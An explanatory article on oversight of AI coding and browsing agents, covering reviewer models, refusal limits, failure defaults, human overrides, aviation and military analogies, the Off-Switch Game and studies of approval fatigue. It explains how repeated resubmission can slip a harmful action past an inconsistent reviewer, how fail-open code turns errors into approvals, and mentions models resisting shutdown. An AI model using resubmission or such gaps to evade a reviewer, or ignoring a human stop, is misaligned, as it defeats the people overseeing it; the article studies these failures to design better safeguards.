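Now suppose one reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic measured on 52 real cases, and the planner submits the same harmful action three times in all. If each verdict is independent of the last, the action gets through with probability

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

Verdicts are seldom independent. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that in a share *r* of cases all the verdicts are the same, and that in the rest they are independent, which makes *r* the correlation between any two. Then

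good plan passes *n* reviewers = *r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ,

bad plan passes within *k* attempts = *r m* + (1 − *r*)[1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ],

where *f* is the false-block rate and *m* the miss rate.

| Correlation *r* | Good plan passes five reviewers | Bad plan passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 27% |
| 1 | 95% | 17% |

When the reviewers' errors are correlated, the figures in both columns improve, but the five reviewers together catch fewer bad plans. If each reviewer misses 17% of bad plans, all five miss about 1 bad plan in 7,000 when their errors are independent, and about 1 in 10 when the correlation is 0.6.

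A perfectly consistent reviewer won't approve a bad plan it has refused just because the planner keeps resubmitting it, but it also won't reverse a mistaken refusal without new information. With five independent reviewers, 99% of good plans pass within three attempts, but if the verdicts never change, 5% stay blocked however often the planner submits them.

Real verdicts fall in between. On 609 identical cases, the two smaller versions of JevAct's judge agreed with the largest on 97.0% and 90.6% of decisions. By contrast, Gomes and McPeak give an example of a case with six approvals and four refusals over ten runs. Such a case would pass within three attempts about 94% of the time.

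A designer can have the software store refusals. If the planner resubmits an identical action and neither the user's instructions nor the state of the system has changed, the software can return the earlier refusal without asking the reviewer again. If either has changed, the reviewer considers the action again. Stored refusals don't catch a reworded version of the same action, which the reviewer has to judge afresh.

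### Circuit breakers and revision budgets

A planner that keeps retrying can eventually get a refused action past an inconsistent reviewer, so most systems limit the number of refusals. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex stops the planner's current turn after 3 refusals in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Claude Code allows 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then hands over to the user, or ends the process if it is running unattended. Parker gives no number for Chrome.

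The limit on consecutive refusals is rarely reached by chance. At Claude Code's false-block rate of 0.4%, three unrelated harmless actions in a row would all be refused about once in 16 million times. Three refusals in a row therefore mean that either the planner is persisting with something the reviewer refuses or the reviewer is repeating a mistake, and either is a good reason to call a person.

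The second limit catches a planner that does approved work between refusals, since any approval resets the first count. Codex counts refusals in the last 50 reviews, while Claude Code keeps a running total. If the reviewer refuses every sixth action, Claude Code stops at the 120th review, when the total reaches 20, but Codex never stops, because 50 reviews contain at most 9 refusals. However, a running total can also stop a long session in which the planner does nothing wrong. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, such a planner reaches 20 refusals after about 5,000 reviewed actions, whereas old refusals drop out of Codex's count.

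Neither limit makes it unlikely that a harmful action eventually passes. If the reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. A breaker limits how long the agent and reviewer can keep disagreeing and brings in someone with more information.

The information sent to the human also matters. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), when a planner runs out of retries, the system permanently blocks the call and sends a human an alert with the full history and all the feedback so far. The human can then see whether the planner kept repeating a bad call or the rule was wrong.

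JevAct takes the opposite approach to the same situation. It allows two revisions of an action that changes data and one revision of a decision to give up or transfer the customer. Once the planner has used these, JevAct carries out the next proposal without checking it. The gate therefore cannot block the planner indefinitely, and it adds at most two extra model calls per action. But the gate has no final veto, so a wrong booking will always go through if the planner submits it three times.

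| System | Limit | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 in a turn | The turn ends with a warning |
| Claude Code | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | The user takes over, or the process ends |
| Chrome | Repeated failures, no number given | The planner can hand control to the user |
| *GuardianAgentBench* | Set by the developer | The call stays blocked and a human gets an alert |
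| JevAct | 2 revisions for changes, 1 for hand-offs | The next proposal runs unchecked |

Reducing JevAct's limit from two revisions to one lowered success on the airline tasks from 72% to 68%, a difference of two tasks out of 50 in a single trial, so the second revision may add very little. Letting the final attempt go unchecked is defensible when a wrong action is easy to reverse and leaving a customer stalled is a serious problem, but it is a poor choice for actions such as deleting branches.

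### Escaping a deadlock with a fixed message

Systems usually stop when they reach a deadlock, but some try to break it. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) had a team of AI sales agents negotiate with a simulated executive called the Gatekeeper. A language model wrote the Gatekeeper's replies, but fixed rules decided whether it agreed to a meeting. The experiment had 30 runs, five in each of six set-ups.

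In the first three set-ups, the agents won a meeting in 3 of 15 runs, always with their first message. In the other 12, they kept politely rewriting and resubmitting their pitch until a loop detector stopped them at the fourth turn.

In the other three, the Gatekeeper would talk only about a link to a confidentiality agreement, and the agents' own rules forbade them to follow it. A simple detector looked for a reply that contained the link when the agents' last message had not repeated it. It found the deadlock in 15 of 15 runs. What happened next depended on the set-up:

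- **No recovery:** the run ended, so 0 of 5 won a meeting.
- **Fixed message:** the software erased the agents' conversation history and sent a message written in advance. All 5 won a meeting.
- **Model-written message:** the software erased the history and asked a model for a new message. All five drafts failed an automatic check, although a model reviewer had approved four of them. The software sent the fixed message instead, and all 5 won a meeting.

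Nakatsu and Wang wrote the fixed message to satisfy the Gatekeeper's rules, and they acknowledge that the experiment has a known solution. The result of 0 against 5 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the runs without recovery ended as soon as the detector fired, which gave the agents no chance to recover on their own. The comparison also doesn't show that erasing the history helped, because the fixed message is the same whatever the agents remember, and the Gatekeeper kept its own memory.

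The more useful results are that a few lines of ordinary code recognized the deadlock every time, and that a model reviewer approved four messages that lacked something the rules required. A team that knows in advance how a deadlock should end can write the final message ahead of time. In the branch example, that message might be a question to the user with a list of the disputed branches.

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a more general way to recover from a refusal. After an evaluator rejects its finished work, the agent can choose to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there instead of repairing the work. This suits a planner that made its mistake well before the rejection, provided it hasn't changed anything that a checkpoint can't restore.

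### When the reviewer gives no verdict

Sometimes the reviewer neither approves nor refuses, because it has crashed, timed out or returned something the software can't read. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops coding agents from leaking data, fails closed, meaning that it blocks the action in all of these cases. Its default timeout is 10 seconds. The paper's reason for blocking is that a leak is irreversible, while a mistaken block only inconveniences a developer. The safety monitor in *AgentRewind* also treats an error or an unreadable reply as a refusal.

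A system can also unintentionally allow an action when its review fails. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, which uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a security policy. The code allows the call if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Five of the check's six possible outcomes allow the call. Two later safeguards would block the action if they received an error, but they are never triggered because the check has already turned every error into an approval. A team can find this kind of fault by switching off the reviewer and seeing which actions still run.

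If failures were random, failing open would do little harm. Suppose the reviewer is unavailable for a share *u* of actions. Failing open raises the miss rate from *m* to *m* + *u*(1 − *m*), and failing closed raises the false-block rate from *f* to *f* + *u*(1 − *f*). With *u* = 1% and Claude Code's published rates, failing open raises the miss rate from 17% to 17.8%, while failing closed raises the false-block rate from 0.4% to 1.4%. If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, failing closed prevents one extra harmful action for about every 1,200 extra false blocks.

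There are still two reasons to fail closed. First, failures probably aren't random, since long or strange commands are more likely to make the reviewer time out or give a garbled answer, and they may also be riskier than average. Second, a block caused by a timeout does little harm if the planner can try again. Codex reports timeouts separately from refusals and includes a note to the planner that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Otherwise the planner might abandon a harmless approach because a server was slow.

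A single rule is not enough for robots, because stopping all action can be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) rejects ordinary commands to a robot whenever its gate fails, but approves a few emergency actions in advance: stopping, releasing a dangerous force, moving to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A coding agent could have a similar list. If its reviewer fails when the agent is halfway through moving a set of files, the agent might still be allowed to put back the ones it has moved.

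### When the human does not answer

Asking the user can end a loop or deadlock only if someone is there to answer. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, lists approval steps without a timeout as a common mistake because they leave agents stalled indefinitely. It recommends passing the request to a second person after a set time or falling back to a safe default.

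If the user doesn't answer an approval prompt in time, the default should depend on what the action would do. A deletion should be refused, as happens in Claude Code when a prompt to delete a critical directory goes unanswered for two minutes. A longer limit gives the user more time to answer but delays the work, unless the planner can do something else in the meantime.

Apache Airflow, an open-source program for scheduling computing jobs, can limit both the number of attempts and the length of a review. In its *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, a person can approve an agent's output, reject it or ask for changes. By default, the person sees at most five versions and must approve or reject the fifth, because asking for more changes makes the task fail. Developers can also set a deadline for the whole review, but there is none by default. In recent versions, a waiting task takes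 up no computing slot, so even an overnight review uses almost no computing resources.

A restart at an outer level can reset a limit set at an inner one. If the five versions run out and the developer has set Airflow to retry failed tasks, the review starts again from the beginning. With three attempts, a person could have to review 15 versions of the same summary. Codex's breaker counts refusals only within a turn, so when a user types "continue", the planner's count starts again from zero. To guarantee that a task will end, a team has to set a limit at the outermost level that can restart it.

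## Who has the last word when the human and the reviewer disagree

When a planner stalls, the decision often goes to a person, who may want to stop something the reviewer allowed or allow something it refused. In most designs, anyone watching can stop the planner at once, but allowing a refused action takes extra steps and is sometimes impossible.

### Why stopping is easier than allowing

The main reason is that a user who wrongly stops a branch clean-up can start it again, while wrongly allowing one may destroy a colleague's work. Stopping also takes less knowledge. An unfamiliar branch name is reason enough to stop, but allowing the deletion requires knowing that nobody needs the branch.

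In the earlier example of 10,000 reviewed actions, 10 of them harmful, a reviewer with Anthropic's published rates would refuse about 48 actions, 40 of them harmless. If the user reconsiders every refusal and gets 10% of them wrong, the user releases an average of 36 harmless actions and 0.83 harmful ones. If each harmless action released saves one retry, the override is worth having only if a harmful action does less damage than about 43 retries (36 / 0.83). Deleting a production database does far more damage than that, but for minor actions the user's override corrects many more mistakes than it makes.

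If the override is too narrow, users may leave the system altogether. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people frustrated by restrictions switch to Codex's Full Access mode, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything.

### Overriding a refusal in Codex

Codex lets the user reopen a refusal, but the reviewer judges the action again. According to OpenAI, it works like this:

1. The user types `/approve`, and Codex lists up to 10 recent refusals from the conversation.
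2. The user picks one action.
3. Codex attaches a marker to that exact action, which shows that the user has approved one retry in the same context.
4. The planner tries again, and the reviewer sees the marker along with everything else.
5. The reviewer allows the action, or refuses again if its policy puts that class of refusal beyond the user's power.

In the branch example, approval to delete one batch would not cover a second batch, or the same batch in another conversation. The marker mostly supplies evidence of the user's consent, which the reviewer often lacked the first time. It cannot help when the policy forbids the action even with that consent.

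A user can write a local policy for the reviewer, and a company can replace part of the default policy through centrally managed settings. If the two conflict, the company's settings take precedence. So while Auto-review is on, the reviewer applies the company's rules even to a request the user has explicitly approved. OpenAI tracks how often users override refusals as one measure of how much the reviewer hinders them.

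### Soft and hard refusals in Claude Code

Claude Code groups refusals by how far a user can override them. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a soft and a hard list of block rules for the reviewer, in addition to the fixed deny rules.

| What refuses the action | What can still let it run |
|---|---|
| A soft rule | The user asks for that exact action, or a listed exception covers it |
| A hard rule | The user leaves auto mode or runs the command personally |
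| A deny rule in the user's own settings | The user changes the rule |
| A deny rule in the company's managed settings | An administrator changes the rule |

A soft rule blocks the deletion of remote branches unless the user names both the operation and its target. "Clean up old branches" is too vague because it doesn't mention the server or any specific branch. If the user writes "Delete the branches login-test and search-test from the server", the reviewer should allow it. The user can say this in the next message, or open a list of recent refusals and mark one for retry. Claude Code then tells the planner that it may try that call again.

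The built-in hard rule bans the agent from sending code or secrets to outside destinations. Anthropic notes that users can still send these by hand, so the rule limits only what the agent will do for them. Sending them by hand also takes a separate, deliberate step, which is useful if a web page or a hurried misreading prompted the request.

The rule is "hard" against requests in a conversation, but it offers less protection against someone who edits the settings. A user can remove the built-in rule by writing a new hard list without the marker that keeps the defaults. A developer's personal exception can also cancel a soft rule that the company added. Anthropic says this combination of company rules and personal exceptions is not a hard policy boundary. Managed deny rules are firmer and apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. Administrators can also disable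 that mode, or auto mode, in settings that users cannot override.

The user can also reserve the final decision in advance. An "ask" rule for pushes makes Claude Code prompt the user before every push, and the reviewer cannot approve one in the user's place. The user can then stop a push that the reviewer would have allowed, without having to watch for it.

### Pausing and taking over in Chrome

In Chrome, the human controls the agent mainly by stopping it and taking over. The agent lists each step in a work log as it goes, and Parker says the user can pause it to take over, or stop the task, at any time. The agent also waits for the user at the confirmations described earlier, even if nobody is watching the log, and the critic's approval is not enough for it to proceed.

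At a payment page, the agent may ask the user to complete the purchase instead of asking for permission to do it. The user can also take control of the tab to get around a mistaken veto, for example to send a legitimate message that the critic blocked. Parker describes no command that forces the critic to accept an action. Taking over is slower than such a command would be, but the person who overrules the critic sees the page and makes the click themselves.

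### Arkin's governor for military robots

Roboticists worked out rules for override in both directions well before language models could act as agents. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a design for armed robots in which a component called the ethical governor can veto the use of a weapon. The governor permits a shot only if the laws of war don't prohibit it and the mission orders require it. In one scenario, enemy fighters have gathered in a cemetery. The orders call for an attack, but the governor refuses because the cemetery is protected cultural property.

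An operator could override the governor either way, under very different conditions:

| | Allowing a forbidden shot | Stopping a permitted shot |
|---|---|---|
| People needed | Two, ideally the operator and an immediate superior | One operator |
| Before it takes effect | The operator reads an explanation of each violated rule and acknowledges it | Nothing, the stop is immediate |
| Afterwards | The system notifies higher authorities, who review the decision | No special notice |

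Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the stop is like a big red button. To make the system fire after it has refused, the two people would send separate coded messages in a set order, and the system would report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using this override and suggest that designers might leave it out, so that the system could err only by not firing.

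They also argue that when a person overrides the robot and orders a forbidden shot, it stops being autonomous and becomes an extension of that person, who takes full responsibility. Claude Code's hard rules shift responsibility in a similar way when they leave the user to run the command personally. Codex shifts less of it, since the planner still carries out the action and the reviewer still has to agree.

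One detail of the design shows how a stop can go wrong. Arkin and colleagues combine the governor's setting and the operator's override with an "exclusive or", so the override reverses whatever the governor decided:

| Governor | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No override | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Override | Can fire |
| May fire | No override | Can fire |
| May fire | Override | Cannot fire |

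Suppose the operator uses the override to block a permitted shot, and the target then moves next to a hospital. The governor's setting changes to "do not fire". If the override is still on, it reverses that setting, so the table now gives "can fire" and only the two-key check can prevent the shot. A separate stop signal that always means "no" avoids this problem. The same applies to software agents, where a single button that flips the reviewer's last verdict would be dangerous, even though it would be simple to build.

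Arkin and colleagues had only partly built the component that handles overrides. In their test, an experimenter logged in as an inexperienced user to check whether the system explained the mission's rules before it started. They did not test either override, so the design is a proposal about where to make overriding harder, with no data on whether operators would use it well.

### The Überlingen collision

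It may not always be safe to let a human overrule the machine. Aviation had left open which of them should prevail when, on July 1, 2002, two aircraft collided over the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard.

One was a Tupolev passenger jet of Bashkirian Airlines, and the other was a Boeing cargo jet flown for DHL. Both were at 36,000 feet, and both carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid them. When two aircraft have it, their units coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The air traffic controller in Zurich could not see these instructions. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, gives the sequence:

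| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the crew to climb, but they keep descending | TCAS tells the crew to descend, and they do |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS tells the crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the crew to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

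The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller was working alone at two screens about ten feet apart and was busy with a third aircraft. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision alert. It had also disabled his main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not notice the message. He had given his first instruction too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry.

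Both crews had followed their training. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller first, while the Boeing's operator taught its crews to follow TCAS even against the controller. The FAA concludes that the planes would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. They might also have missed each other if both crews had ignored it, since the Tupolev on the same path would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing had the Boeing stayed at 36,000 feet. Either order of priority could have worked that night if both crews had followed the same one.

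Before the collision, international guidance already favoured TCAS over the controller, though not consistently. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO (2002), pointed out in a letter that it had told pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict in its 1997 pilot-training objectives. In its procedures, ICAO also told controllers not to redirect an aircraft once the pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. After the collision, the BFU recommended making the pilots' duty explicit, and ICAO adopted stronger rules that applied from November 27, 2003. Under the wording ICAO (2003) published, pilots must follow the TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

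ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for pilots to follow the collision avoidance system, TCAS, over an air traffic controller. The controller may not know that TCAS has issued an instruction, and TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft, so a crew that departs from its own may fly into the other aircraft. This nearly happened over Japan in 2001, when a controller confused two flight numbers and the crew of a Boeing 747 followed his instruction to descend instead of their TCAS instruction. The sudden manoeuvre that avoided a collision seriously injured nine people.

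Pilots may still depart from a TCAS instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of approaching ground take priority over TCAS. The pilots therefore keep the last word in an emergency. TCAS takes priority over the air traffic controller for less than a minute, and only on whether to climb or descend.

A coding agent's reviewer seldom has as good a claim to priority as TCAS. A branch deletion can usually wait, and the user knows what they want better than the reviewer does. The case for the reviewer is stronger when it has information the user lacks, such as that a branch holds unsaved work or that a destination is public. Even then, showing the user that information is often better than removing the override. The BFU similarly recommended that aircraft automatically send TCAS instructions to the controller's screen.

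By that standard, Claude Code gives the user too little information. In most sessions, Anthropic now shows a fixed message, "Blocked by classifier", because the reviewer scores an action's severity without writing an explanation. A user who insists on the action may never learn what the reviewer objected to, whereas Arkin and colleagues' operator would have had to read the rule before breaking it.

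### When a planner gains by letting a human decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a planner that wants good results for its user does better to let a person decide whether to stop it, even when it expects its plan to help.

In this model, a robot is considering an action but is unsure how much it is worth to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's only objective is to maximize value to the human, and being off is worth 0.

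Take a plan that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Dropping the plan is worth 0.
- Waiting for a human who always chooses correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the bad plan and allows the good one.

The planner gains from the human's veto because the veto carries information that the planner lacks. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

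6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*,

which is better than dropping the plan until *e* reaches 6/14, or about 43%. Even a rather unreliable human is worth asking here.

The result depends heavily on how confident the planner is. The same calculation with other probabilities gives:

| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Perfect human decides | Waiting is best while the human's error rate is below |
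|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A planner that is 99% sure it is right would do better to ignore a human who errs 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, for the limiting case, that if the robot is certain what the action is worth, waiting for the human's decision is optimal only if the human never errs. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the model and likewise warns that a robot may ignore the human if it is too certain and thinks the human irrational.

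This is a serious weakness if the planner's confidence is misplaced. Suppose it assigns a plan a 99% chance of being good when the true figure is 60%. It acts at once and loses 2 on average, whereas waiting for a human with a 20% error rate would have been worth 6 − 2.8 = 3.2. The planner has the least incentive to wait when it most overrates its plan, so designers should not let it decide whether a stop takes effect.

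A constant error rate is also a simplification. In the paper's own version, the human errs less when more is at stake, and lets an action of value *U* proceed with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)),

where a larger *β* means a less reliable human. With *β* = 5, the human wrongly stops the +10 plan about 12% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 plan only about 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.1, compared with 4.3 if the human erred 12% of the time on both. People who look harder at dangerous requests are worth more than their average accuracy suggests.

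The opposite holds when the human has stopped reading the plans. If they approve 97% of plans regardless of content, waiting for their answer is worth 0.97 × −2, or about −1.9, and the planner would do better to drop the plan. The argument works only if the human's answer depends on the plan's quality.

A designer can use this formal model to ask how often a person must be right for their stops and approvals to improve the result. It does not describe how current planners decide, because a language model does not choose actions by computing these values, and developers cannot simply give it the robot's single goal.

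### Making a stop work in the middle of a task

A stop button is of little use if part of the system keeps running. Suppose the main agent has divided 60 branches among three subagents for deletion, and the user presses stop after they have deleted 10. If the software halts only the main agent, the subagents may delete the other 50. The stop has to reach every subagent, background script and queued command. It should also cancel unused approvals, or the planner could use an old one when the user resumes the session for a different purpose.

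Halting everything instantly can do damage. For example, the planner may rename a branch on the server by copying it under the new name and then deleting the original. An interruption between these steps leaves two copies, which is untidy but harmless, but if the planner deletes the original first, the same interruption leaves none. A planner should therefore order its steps so that a stop between any two of them leaves a usable state. Where that is impossible, the software needs a short list of steps that it may still run after a stop to finish or reverse the work, like the emergency actions that *AuthGuard-R* approves in advance for robots.

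The user may also want to restore what the planner has already deleted. A git branch is essentially a name that points to a saved version of the code. Since nobody knows when a stop will come, the software has to record the name and version before each deletion. The user can then restore the branch for as long as the server keeps that version. Some actions, such as sending an email or publishing a password, can't be undone, so a stop helps only if it comes before them.

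All of this belongs in the software around the planner. Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, so a stop should not depend on the planner's cooperation.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will make some of these powers compulsory. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

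- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last point plainly covers stopping what a reviewer allowed, and "in a safe state" rules out a stop button that leaves the work half done and dangerous. It is less clear whether a person must also be able to allow what a reviewer refused. If a refusal counts as the system's output, the fourth point suggests that they must. A hard rule like Claude Code's probably still complies, because the person can disregard the refusal and act without the agent, and because the article requires only what is proportionate.

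Article 14 requires two people for one use, much as Arkin and colleagues did. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The article allows exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control where the requirement is disproportionate under other law.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include sorting job applications and assessing credit, the duties now begin on December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they begin in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

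An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete branches, but it could become part of a high-risk system if a company used it to screen job applicants. Article 14 assigns oversight to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, and does not mention agents or automated reviewers. A company could use a reviewer model to help those people but could not name the model as the overseer.

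## How well people review and override

Giving a person the final say improves decisions only if that person can tell bad proposals from good ones, even after approving dozens of harmless ones. The largest test so far suggests that people who approve a coding agent's commands one by one rarely do this. They may do better when reviewing plans or responding to a few plainly worded prompts, but there is less evidence for this.

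### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

For the study that also measured Claude Code's reviewer, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. Each worked through a coding session in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The AI reviewer judged the same commands:

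| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

When the reviewer and a tester disagreed, the reviewer was right 800 times and the tester 6 times. Having testers check everything the reviewer allowed would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked but 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch.

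Testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt the more prompts they see. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

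With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The figure is a much less certain guide to ordinary work. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully than someone whose database is at risk. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and one dangerous command per session is probably more than most developers see.

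The comparison may also make the reviewer look better than it is. A planted command may be unrelated to the work in progress, which could make it easier to spot than a planner's own overstepping. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer or the testers refused in this study, and a reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053. The reviewer's low false-block rate comes from a different test. Still, the testers would have had to be far more careful to close a gap of 75 points.

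Some people do check every action carefully. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, it conceded that the mode is arguably a step backwards for them. The August study had no comparison group of such people.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the next day that he accepted the main conclusion, because asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly doesn't make them safe. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

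### An independent comparison with different results

The nearest thing to an outside check is a smaller experiment, though it is not a replication. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of these were part of the task, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions. Each person used one of three arrangements:

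| Arrangement | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allows some actions and asks the person about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The person sets rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People who decided on every action blocked more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. The prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and the session took about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue. The overreach in Yan's study was also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands. In the first group, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Many of those who approved the call probably noticed that it was extra and didn't mind.

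In the second arrangement, the model passed all seven overreach actions to the person, and people approved 46% of them. In the earlier example, a user reconsiders every refusal and approves 10% of the harmful actions among them, which releases 0.83 harmful actions. If the user approved 46% instead, 3.8 would be released.

In the third group, "never" rules stopped all 31 actions they covered. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so comparisons with the other two groups are somewhat weaker.

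### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic reads this as a sign that many people click without looking. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect human reviewer would approve 99.9%. A better test is whether the commands users refuse are the harmful ones, which requires planted or labelled cases.

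Users' settings are clearer evidence that they want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

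Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much damage each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that scored at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

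These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 63/1,000 = 6.3% and 63/2,625 = 2.4%, even though both modes were equally dangerous. Flagging could also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. In addition, people choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do riskier work. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence.

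### Fatigue, automation bias and prompts nobody can judge

Approval fatigue is one of several reasons people let harmful actions through. Another is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which human overseers are meant to guard against under the EU AI Act. Showing fewer prompts would help users who have stopped reading them out of fatigue, but it may not help users who read them and assume the agent knows best.

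*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, and that they monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. In one experiment, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Long-standing Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than newer users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have probably moved from approving each step to watching the agent work.

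Wu and colleagues also surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, asking how often they approve seven kinds of action "without close review", from internet access to destructive commands. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one kind. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully are evidently no more careful with permission prompts. Only 20% kept a log or audit of what their agents did, so most had no easy way to find a mistaken approval later.

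Knowing about the risks of agents didn't seem to make developers review more carefully. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who delegate more may simply hear about more problems, so the difference does not show that warnings make people careless. The survey also relies on self-reports, and its sample does not represent developers in general.

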